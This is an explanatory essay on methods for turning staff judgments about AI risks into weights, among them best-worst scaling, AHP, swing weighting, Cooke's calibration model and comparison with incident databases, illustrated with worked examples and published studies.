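Respondents who must rank every risk cannot call them all important. Ranking takes only one question, but it takes a long time to answer. Ordering 10 risks determines which risk ranks higher in each of 45 pairs, and ordering 24 does so for 276 pairs. Most people know which risks they would put at the top and bottom of a list of 24, and will order the middle more or less arbitrarily. It helps to have them sort the list into three piles of eight first, then order each pile.

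The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) advises British civil servants on choosing between options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. It notes that people asked to rank the same items twice tend to give the same order, but their direct ratings of how strongly they prefer each item are less consistent. The simplest remedy it gives is to ask for the ranking first and the ratings afterwards.

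An order contains no distances, so the company has to supply them with a formula. One common rule, the rank sum, gives the last of *n* risks one point, the next-to-last two points and so on, then divides by the total. Another, the rank-order centroid, takes the average of all sets of weights that fit the order:

> weight of the risk in place *r* = (1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

For the engineer's three risks, the rank sum gives weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the centroid gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With 24 risks, the top one gets 0.08 under the rank sum and 0.16 under the centroid. This twofold difference comes entirely from the choice of rule. Full rankings are therefore a poor basis for weights, though they work well for a rank correlation, which uses only the order.

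### Picking a few

In a forced choice, the respondent picks a fixed number of risks from the list, say five. This takes one question whether the list has 10 risks or 24. A risk's weight is the number of people who picked it divided by the total number of picks.

Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, used this format at Microsoft. In July 2025 they emailed 8,000 randomly chosen software developers there, and 1,193 responded. They kept 860 responses after removing those that were incomplete, careless or from people who had never used AI tools. For up to three kinds of work, such as coding or testing, each developer picked the five of eight responsible-AI principles that mattered most for AI tools in that work. Because each developer picked five, the percentages choosing each principle total 500, and dividing each percentage by 500 gives that principle's weight.

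| Principle | Picked by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 85% | 0.17 |
| Privacy and security | 77% | 0.15 |
| Transparency | 72% | 0.14 |
| Goal maintenance (the tool keeps to the user's aims as they change) | 68% | 0.14 |
| AI accountability (the user can trace where an output came from) | 67% | 0.13 |
| Steerability (the user can redirect the tool) | 67% | 0.13 |
| Fairness | 32% | 0.06 |
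| Inclusiveness | 32% | 0.06 |

People who picked five of eight principles at random would choose each one 62.5% of the time, so the 67% for steerability is close to chance. The 85% at the top and the two figures of 32% at the bottom are clearer results. The format also caps each weight at 0.20, even for a principle that all 860 developers picked.

Choudhuri and colleagues warn against treating the low figures as permission to neglect fairness. They write that the results do not prescribe policy or imply that any principle is optional, and that what people prioritise does not settle what they ought to prioritise. They suggest reading the results as an "order of operations" for current tools. One developer, whose comment supports this caution, wrote that all the principles were important but "the basics aren't even done well", so the basics got the votes. This developer was judging the urgency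 of further work rather than the importance of each principle.

The picks also changed with the task. According to the study's statistical model, a typical developer had about a 17% chance of picking fairness for development work and 39% for work such as documentation and mentoring. If a company asks about AI in general, respondents will have different uses in mind. Because these developers were judging tools for their own work, their answers don't show how a frontier AI company's staff would rank risks to the public.

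Before choosing the format, the researchers tried several others, including ranking, dividing points and best-worst scaling. Their testers preferred picking a few principles and explaining the trade-offs. But when the list is long, each item gets few picks. If a company had 50 employees each choose their top three concerns from 24 risks, as Saeri and colleagues did with their experts, it would have 150 picks, an average of about six per risk. That might identify the top risks but could not separate those in the middle of the list.

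### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each respondent by showing the list in small sets, usually of four. In each set, the respondent marks the most important risk and the least important. If she marks A as most important and D as least, we know she ranks A above B, C and D, and ranks both B and C above D. Her two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

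In *Introduction and overview of the book*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the method, Louviere says he devised it in 1987 and at first had no idea how it worked. In its first published use, in 1992, he and Adam Finn measured public concern about food safety. The people they surveyed cared little about the issue, and the result helped stop an expensive advertising campaign meant to convince people that their food was safe.

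*You are an expert annotator* (2024), a paper on labelling emotions in text, gives the usual score:

> score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1, for a risk that everyone always marks as least important, to 1. The usual advice is to write 1.5 to 2 times as many different sets as there are items, which means 15 to 20 sets for 10 risks and 36 to 48 for 24. Nobody has to answer all of them, and each person typically answers 8 to 15, according to Quirk's. A company with 24 risks could therefore divide 48 sets among four questionnaires of 12 sets each. Every respondent would then see each risk about twice, and each risk would appear in eight different sets across the four questionnaires.

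Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested whether best-worst scaling is more reliable than rating. They collected best-worst answers for the same 3,207 terms, randomly split each format's answers in half, and measured how well the scores from the two halves agreed. The rank correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For 83 difficult phrases, which were positive but contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Risks are complicated items too, so the larger difference may be more relevant.

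Best-worst scaling also needed less than a third as many answers as ratings did to reach 0.95. But the researchers counted one best-worst answer, which requires reading four terms and making two choices, as equal to one rating of one term. They did not measure effort, so the saving in working time is probably smaller. Agreement between the two halves also shows only that a result is repeatable, not that it is correct.

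The method's scores rise with agreement as well as with strength of feeling, and the counts do not separate the two. This matters more for risks than for words. Suppose all 100 employees think fraud is slightly more important than leaks. Fraud will rank above leaks in every set that contains both, just as it would if everyone thought fraud ten times as important. The scores are also relative. As Louviere notes, the worst option in a set may still be acceptable, or the best one unacceptable. Staff who think every risk on the list is under control can therefore produce the same scores as staff who are frightened by all of them.

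Turning the scores into weights requires another assumption, because about half of them are negative. Suppose that in 100 showings people marked fraud as best 50 times and as worst 5 times, and marked medical advice as best 10 times and as worst 40 times. The scores are 0.45 and −0.30. Adding 1 to both makes them positive and gives fraud about twice the weight of medical advice. A company could instead assume that people's chance of marking a risk as best is proportional to its weight, and their chance of marking it as worst is inversely proportional to it. The weight is then roughly proportional to the square root of the best count divided by the worst count, which is 3.16 for fraud and 0.50 for medical advice, so fraud gets more than six times the weight. Because the conversions can give such different results, a company should choose one before it sees the data.

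### Pairwise comparison and AHP

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, respondents compare two risks at a time and state directly how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (absolutely more important). With *n* risks there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

Our engineer rates fraud over leaks as 3, fraud over medical advice as 5, and leaks over medical advice as 2. These answers fill the upper right of a table, and the lower left holds their reciprocals. To get the weights, we multiply the numbers in each row, take the *n*th root (here the cube root) to get the row's geometric mean, and divide by the sum of the means:

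> *g*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ₁ × *a*ᵢ₂ × … × *a*ᵢₙ)^(1/*n*)
>
> *w*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ / (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

| | A | B | C | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fraud) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| B (leaks) | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| C (medical advice) | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Column total | 1.53 | 4.50 | 8.00 | | |

Her answers do not quite fit together. If A matters three times as much as B, and B twice as much as C, then A should matter six times as much as C, but she answered 5. The consistency ratio (CR) measures such mismatches:

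> λ = the sum of each column total multiplied by that risk's weight
>
> CI = (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1)
>
> CR = CI / RI

Perfectly consistent answers make λ equal to *n*. Here λ is 3.0037, so the consistency index (CI) is 0.0018. RI is the random index, the typical CI of tables filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three items. The ratio is therefore about 0.003, far below the customary limit of 0.10, but a low ratio shows only that she did not contradict herself. If she had said that medical advice was five times as important as fraud and kept her other two answers, the ratio would have been about 1.2, and the company would have had to ask her again.

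Another way to compute the weights is to divide every number by its column total and then average each row. *Assessing Financial Statement Risks among MCDM Techniques* (Abdullah, Revzon and Abdullah, 2025) uses this method in applying AHP to the financial risks of a vegetable-oil company. For the engineer's answers, it gives the same weights to two decimal places.

The same person has now given fraud a weight of 0.65 in one format and 0.38 in another. The AHP figure preserves the wide margin, but AHP's labels can exaggerate differences. In the version of Saaty's scale that Abdullah and colleagues use, a 3 stands for "slightly preferred", and many people who choose that label would be surprised to learn that they have tripled a risk's weight. Ratings compress differences instead, so her real opinion may well lie between the two figures. Asking for the ratio as a number ("how many times as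 important?") avoids the labels, though the question is harder to answer.

Comparing every pair of risks also takes a long time. Ten risks need 45 comparisons and 24 need 276, which would take over an hour at 15 seconds each. The table of random indices that Abdullah and colleagues reproduce stops at 15 items. Sorting the 24 risks into six groups of four cuts the task to 51 comparisons, 15 between groups and 36 within them. A risk's final weight is its group's weight multiplied by its own weight within the group. The Government Analysis Function notes that pairwise methods take more time and that their results are harder to explain, though the extra answers make it possible to check consistency.

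### Dividing 100 points

A respondent who divides 100 points among the risks sets the weights herself, so the company needs no formula to derive them. If the engineer gives fraud 60 points, leaks 25 and medical advice 15, the weights are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. She can also express any ratio between risks.

The problem with dividing 100 points among risks is the arithmetic. According to Quirk's, many respondents struggle with this task, the results can be noisy, and it becomes difficult with more than about ten items. An even split over 24 risks would give each 4.17 points. People like round numbers, and someone who assigns points in multiples of five can cover at most 20 risks, so at least four get zero, perhaps only because the points ran out.

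With 10 risks, the respondent can divide the points among them in one question, preferably with a running total on the screen. With 24, the company can use the same six groups of four. The respondent divides 100 points among the groups and then another 100 within each group, which makes seven short tasks. If the respondent gives misuse 30 points and gives fraud half of the points within misuse, the weight of fraud is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15.

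### Important over what range?

Decision analysts object to every format so far when it asks only how "important" a risk is. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of a family buying a car. The family would call safety very important and give it a large weight. But if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety cannot help them choose, and its weight should be low. The Government Analysis Function therefore rejects weights that people assign from the names of the criteria alone.

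A company choosing between safety projects is in the same position. Its staff will agree that helping a terrorist build a weapon is worse than leaking addresses. But suppose more work on leaks would cut the number of people affected from 200,000 a year to 10,000, while the weapons safeguards are already so strict that more work on them would change little. Leaks should then get the larger weight in this decision, even though the staff still think helping the terrorist is worse.

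In the usual model, the total value of an option is *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where each *v* runs from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 100 at the best. A weight therefore measures how much the whole move from worst to best is worth, and it has no definite meaning unless both levels are specified.

Swing weighting builds the end points into the question. The company first writes down a worst and a best level for every risk. Respondents then imagine that all the risks are at their worst and choose the one they would most like to move to its best level. That move, or swing, scores 100. They score every other swing in comparison with it, so a swing worth half as much gets 50. Dividing by the total gives the weights:

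> *w*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Suppose the engineer scores the swings at 100 for fraud, 80 for leaks and 20 for medical advice. The weights are then 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The company later finds that the work on leaks would achieve only half the reduction it had hoped for. If she values every spared victim equally, her score for leaks falls to 40 and its weight to 0.25. If she had been asked how important "privacy" is, she would have given the same answer before and after this finding.

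Weighting ten risks takes one choice and nine scores, and weighting 24 takes one choice and 23 scores. It is harder to write two levels for each risk, 20 or 48 in all, and to make sure that people read them, because respondents in a hurry will judge the risks by their names again. The Treasury's method therefore relies on a workshop with a trained facilitator, and the guidance sets aside at least half a day for all but the simplest exercise. With a long list, the group can weight the risks within each category first, then compare the categories using the top-scoring swing in each.

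Participants sometimes refuse to give a score because "it depends". The Government Analysis Function treats this as a warning that two items are not independent. For instance, the value of preventing model theft depends on how much the model's misuse safeguards achieve, since a thief can remove them. Rewriting the items is usually easier than finding a more complicated formula.

Small errors in weights can change which option wins. In the Treasury's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. When the group raises the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60% and lowers two others, C wins by 83 to 82.5. A company should try a few plausible sets of weights before acting on one.

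If swing weights are to be compared with incident records, the natural range runs from last year's level of harm to none. If the questionnaire gives last year's level from the incident records, the answers are no longer independent of those records, and agreement between the two proves little. Without that figure, respondents have to guess the range, and it would be better to ask them directly for probabilities and severities. Swing weighting is therefore more useful after the comparison, when the company decides which work to fund.

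### Combining the answers of many people

The simplest way to combine people's weights is to take the mean for each risk. The means still add up to 1, but one person with extreme views can shift them. If nine people give bioweapons 0.05 and a tenth gives them 0.95, the mean is 0.14, nearly three times the weight the other nine gave. The median is 0.05, but medians may not add up to 1, so the company has to divide each one by their total.

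Combining several people's answers on AHP's scale requires a geometric mean. Suppose one person says that A is nine times as important as B, and another says the reverse. The ordinary mean of 9 and 1/9 is about 4.6 in both directions, so A would be 4.6 times as important as B, and B 4.6 times as important as A. The geometric mean is 1, which sensibly makes A and B equally important.

The main ways to combine rankings are the median rank, which OWASP used for its practitioners' vote, and the Borda count. With four risks, the Borda count gives a risk three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for last. Suppose five employees rank four risks. Three rank them in the order fraud, leaks, medical advice, runaway agents. The other two rank them in the order leaks, medical advice, runaway agents, fraud.

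| Risk | Ranks from the five employees | Median rank | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Leaks | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Medical advice | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Runaway agents | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 2 |

Fraud leads by median rank, but leaks lead by Borda count. The median doesn't depend on how low the two dissenters ranked fraud, and would still be 1 if they had ranked it second. The Borda count does reflect how low they ranked it, but it also depends on what else is on the list. If the company drops medical advice and runaway agents from the list, fraud beats leaks by three points to two, even though nobody has changed which of the two they rank higher.

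Either leader can be right, depending on what the company wants. A company that wants to know what most of its staff put first should use the median, and one that wants a priority few people would object to should use the Borda count. It should choose the method in advance and publish the individual rankings too, because managers need to know about a split of three against two.

### Which format for which purpose

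A frontier developer with 24 risks and a hundred or more respondents could use best-worst scaling to rank the risks, then ask the same people to divide 100 points among the top six or so. The points would show how far apart respondents place those risks, which matters most at the top of the ranking. The table's figures for grouped lists assume six groups of four risks.

| Purpose | Format | Work for 10 risks | Work for 24 risks | Main danger |
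|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping minor risks from a draft list | Importance ratings | 10 ratings | 24 ratings | Weights too close together |
| Rank correlation, with a short list | Full ranking | One ordering | One ordering, in three piles | Arbitrary order in the middle |
| Finding the top few concerns of busy people | Forced choice | One question | One question | Little information on the rest |
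| Ordering a long list with many respondents | Best-worst scaling | About 10 sets each | About 12 sets each | Agreement mistaken for strength of feeling |
| Detailed weights from a few specialists | Pairwise comparison with AHP | 45 comparisons | 276, or 51 in groups | Labels that exaggerate ratios |
| Weights for a short list without a conversion formula | Division of 100 points | One division | Seven divisions, in groups | Round numbers and accidental zeros |
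| Deciding which safety work to fund | Swing weighting | One choice and 9 scores | One choice and 23 scores | Respondents who ignore the stated ranges |

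## Asking for probabilities and severities

Suppose an engineer estimates a 70% chance that at least one AI-enabled fraud will cost more than $10 million in the next twelve months. The company can later compare her estimate with what happened, because it is a claim about the world over a stated period, in units that a coder can also apply to incidents. If she instead gives fraud a weight of 0.38, the company can't check it this way, because nothing that happens next year could show that she was wrong.

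A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability estimate was good, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. But if a staff member gives fifty events a 70% chance each, about 35 should happen, and something is wrong with her estimates if only 15 do. This check needs many forecasts of events common enough to happen within the forecast period, so it is little help in judging estimates for a disaster that has never happened.

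### How the MIT study ran its three rounds

Saeri and colleagues asked for probabilities in their Delphi study of 24 risks. They invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's nomination, and 163 of those completed the survey. Other experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive pieces of research. The study then ran as follows:

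1. In September 2025, the experts read the definitions and gave their first ratings, with written reasons if they wished. They rated only the risks they claimed to know, so environmental harm had 34 raters and lack of transparency had 163.
2. In October, they saw histograms of the panel's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings.
3. In November, they did the same with October's results.

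Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. To save effort, the survey filled in each person's earlier answers, which also made keeping them the easiest option. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the expert firmly believed it. The published examples of feedback on severity come only from the third round, so experts may have had just one chance to revise their severity estimates.

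Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 points among five levels, once for each of the two scenarios. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, reports asking "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years. This wording doesn't specify whether a level refers to the worst single event or to the total harm from all events. Thousands of frauds may each be "negligible" but together cost billions. An incident coder grades one event at a time, so a company should ask about the worst single incident or the number of incidents at each level.

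These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

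The means are so close that a company can learn almost nothing from the order within this group. The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far it may be from the truth. A panel whose members all made the same mistake would still have a narrow interval. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

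The probabilities may be too high. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. The researchers say that nobody assessed this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated, but few readers of the separate figures will realise that they could imply a number this high. The researchers also found the estimates broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose test, since an estimate of 20% would pass it against a forecast of 2%.

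We also can't tell from the results what developers' staff believe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page, describes a panel of risk practitioners from banks and other large companies, staff of national AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers. Saeri and colleagues do not report severity separately for industry respondents or for the nine from frontier developers, and nine would be too few for a useful comparison.

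### Why averaging severity levels misleads

The study's scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. Physical harm and financial loss are the easiest to put in numbers:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
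| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. Coders who grade incidents on this scale need to follow the same rule. The scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion, a gap the researchers acknowledge.

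MIT FutureTech's interactive chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, explains that the study calculates a mean by multiplying each severity level's number by its probability and adding the results. For example, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 give an "expected severity" of 2.55.

Suppose risk A is certain to cause harm at level 3, which means at most 99 casualties. Risk B has a 60% chance of causing harm at level 1 and a 40% chance of causing harm at level 5, which means over a million deaths. A's mean severity level is 3.0 and B's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, so A ranks higher. But B's expected deaths exceed 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400,000, more than 4,000 times as many as A's. Ranking by the mean fails here because it treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from level 1 to level 2.

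The study's own results also include a risk with a higher probability of catastrophe but a lower mean severity than another. With extra mitigations, the panel's probability of a catastrophe from AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with people's, fell by 8 percentage points to 9%. Without them it must have been about 17%, well above the 12.8% for false information. But false information is among the top five risks by mean severity, and misalignment is not.

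A company can avoid the problem by assigning an amount of harm to each level before it averages:

> expected loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + *p*₄*L*₄ + *p*₅*L*₅

Here *p* is the probability of a level and *L* is a typical loss at that level. For the probabilities in MIT's example, we might take $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion as typical losses at levels 2 to 4, and ignore level 1. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the lowest figure the scale allows, the expected loss is about $5.2 billion. If it costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $50 billion. In both cases, at least 97% of the total comes from the 5% chance of a catastrophe, the estimate that is hardest to check against incident records.

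I would not rank risks by expected loss alone. I would publish the probability of each severity level, followed by expected loss under two or three values for the worst level. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets readers sort the risks by the catastrophic share instead of the mean. The page describes this share as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but each expert divided 100 points among the levels. A 20% average can mean that everyone gave catastrophe 20 points, or that a fifth of the panel gave it 100 and the rest gave it none.

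### Calibration and Cooke's classical model

People are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time and their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. To settle doubts like METR's about staff judgment, a company can measure its staff's calibration by asking them questions whose answers it knows or will soon learn.

Roger Cooke's classical model turns the results into weights for people. Respondents answer a set of such questions, known as seed questions, along with the questions the company really cares about. For each quantity, they give a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is lower. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high value. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under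 dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that measures the departure from this pattern:

> *T* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

*N* is the number of questions, and each *s* is the share of true values that fell in that interval. An empty interval adds nothing to *T*. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a *T* at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means luck is a poor explanation for the misses.

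Somebody could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. For each question, a background range covers everyone's values and the true value, plus 10% on each side. If *p* is the probability of an interval and *r* is the share of the background range that interval occupies, the information score is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the four intervals, averaged over the questions. A person's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

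### Forecasting next quarter's incidents

Staff could forecast incident counts as their seed questions. In late September, the company would pick ten kinds of harm from its list. For each, it would ask staff how many incidents from October to December will be in its log by the end of January. Somebody outside the forecasting group would code the incidents.

One question is about leaks of private information. An engineer answers 4, 9 and 20, a researcher answers 8, 10 and 12, and a product manager answers 2, 12 and 60. The log ends up with 14 leaks. That is between the middle and high values for the engineer and the manager, but above the researcher's high value. Their information scores on this question are 1.13, 2.28 and 0.27, and to keep things simple, suppose that they average the same over all ten. The full results might look like this, with a cut-off of 0.05:

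| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | | |
| Engineer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Researcher | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.28 | 0 |
| Product manager | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The researcher was overconfident, since nine of the ten counts should have fallen within the researcher's ranges and only four did. The manager's answers were cautious but gave the company little information. The company would then use the weights to combine the three people's answers about risks whose outcomes it cannot yet observe.

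Ten questions are only a rough test. If one more count had exceeded the engineer's high value instead of falling just below it, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 49 studies that used between 7 and 21 seed questions, most often ten. They think the test can detect only large differences between people, though they say such differences usually exist. True values fell at the extremes of experts' ranges far too often, so the researcher's mistake is common.

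Errors in forecasts for a single quarter can also share a cause. If a popular new product doubles usage in November, all ten counts may rise together, and a well-calibrated person will miss many of them. In Calleo's simulations with related questions, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. He estimates that 18 to 21 questions in three real studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. It seems wise to collect forecasts over at least four quarters before giving anyone zero weight. The company could also ask for each harm's share of all incidents, which would depend less on total usage.

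When a harm is so rare that the most likely count is zero, the low and middle estimates will both be zero, so the company should instead ask for the probability of at least one incident. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. The score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In an example by Nane and Cooke, one forecaster's rain probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly and score 0.34. Another forecaster gives probabilities from 5% to 45% for days when it rains 1% of the time, and from 55% to 95% for days when it rains 99% of the time. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but scores 0.18. A company may well prefer the second forecaster, who can clearly tell wet days from dry ones, but it should report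 calibration separately.

### Does weighting people by accuracy help?

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested the model on 530 experts and 580 seed questions from 49 studies. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

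The measure of success was calibration times information, which also sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this measure may have favoured Cooke's method in an earlier comparison, where it beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. The objection applies here too. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also cites research in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse.

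Comparing plain forecast errors avoids the objection. Cooke and colleagues used the average of the experts' middle values as their benchmark. Its typical error was 1.46 times that of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions, and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted combination. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, and weighting by performance cut the error by only about another 12%. That figure may be too high, because Cooke and colleagues appear to have set and tested the weights on the same questions in this comparison.

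To combine people's ranges properly, a company has to average the probabilities, not the end points. If one person's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which neither person believes. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle values averaged 533, while the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true number, 200.

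A company could start by asking staff for ranges and weighting their answers equally, then weight them by performance once it has a year of forecasts. It should also require their forecasts to beat a simple rule, such as repeating last quarter's count. The performance weights will still be most credible for common harms, where the company least needs staff opinions. An employee who forecasts leaks well may have no special insight into whether a model will help someone make a pathogen.

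### Should colleagues see each other's answers?

In a Delphi study, participants see each other's answers, which can expose a badly worded question. After reading the panel's comments, one expert in the MIT study asked whether "harm" meant all the harm from an AI system or only the excess over what would happen without it. The expert gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function that works worse for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover. In Anthropic's survey, several staff also turned out to have a different threshold in mind, and a shared round of comments might have revealed this without singling anyone out.

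Colleagues also know different things. Security staff may have seen an attack that product engineers never heard about, and researchers may know what the next model can do. If everyone answers alone, each estimate leaves out most of what the staff know.

The main argument against sharing is that anonymity is hard to keep within one company. People may recognise a senior colleague from a turn of phrase or a detail about a project, and move towards that colleague's view. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with status, so deference could easily make the estimates worse. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts gave their estimates confidentially to an independent facilitator to limit the influence of peers and groups.

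Sharing also makes agreement less informative. Forty people who converge after reading the same summary do not provide forty independent pieces of evidence, and whoever writes the summary can influence all of them. In the MIT study, an AI system wrote at least some of the summaries, though experts could read the original comments below them.

The company should compare incident records with the private answers from the first round, because these show what each group believed before it heard from the others. After that round, it can share people's reasons without names or job titles, let them revise their answers, and use the second answers for its decisions. It should publish both sets, counting only people who answered twice, so that dropouts don't look like changes of mind. If it also asks for the quarterly incident forecasts in both rounds, it can score them to find out whether sharing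 reasons made its staff more accurate.

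## Deriving risk weights from incident records

To check the risk weights derived from staff answers, a company needs a second set computed from recorded incidents. The calculation is simple, but incident sources differ in which events they collect and which harms they miss, so the choice of source can determine which risk ranks highest.

### What each source records

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both collect published reports, mostly news stories. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does this automatically, using a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the entries of the AI Incident Database by risk, cause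 and severity. The tracker collects no reports of its own. CVE and GHSA, a similar register run by GitHub, list software vulnerabilities. A developer may also keep an internal log of complaints, misuse and failures in its own products.

| Source | Size | What an entry describes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Highest incident number 1,828 in mid-November 2026 | A harm or near harm that somebody reported publicly | Slow or diffuse harms, and events outside the English-language press |
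| AIAAIC | 342 records in Lambros and Wilson's sample | A harm or controversy involving AI | Harms that no journalist wrote about |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565 in early December 2026 | A harm in the news, or an event that might lead to one | Harms that no journalist wrote about |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 | An entry from the AI Incident Database, with codes added | Whatever that database misses |
| CVE, GHSA and a third register, OSV | 6,297 records in Lambros and Wilson's sample | A flaw in software | Whether anyone exploited the flaw, and who suffered |
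| Developer's internal log | Known only to the developer | An event involving the company's own products | Harm done after an output leaves the product, and other companies' incidents |

The OECD's total is the largest partly because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. Nine of the top 17 entries on the OECD monitor in early December were hazards, including warnings from a Swiss regulator, Denmark's central bank and the Greek prime minister. When Elon Musk said that AI could lead to human extinction, the software created an entry and gave its harm type as "Physical (death)". A company that counts such entries is measuring how worried public figures are, which is perceived risk again, so it should keep only the entries marked as incidents.

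For the AI Incident Database, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten groups:

| Group | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 18% |
| Political influence | 25 | 17% |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 13% |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 12% |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | 8% |
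| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 8% |
| Chatbots, self-harm and violence | 11 | 7% |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 7% |
| Public-sector decisions and civil rights | 8 | 5% |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 3% |

Using these shares as risk weights would be a mistake, because they partly reflect where Atherton looked. He became curious about manipulated media in Kosovo's elections and worked backwards through the local press. Of the 25 political incidents, 14 appear from their titles to come from Kosovo. Without them, the political share would fall from 17% to 8%. Atherton also warns that the groups do not measure how often each harm occurred.

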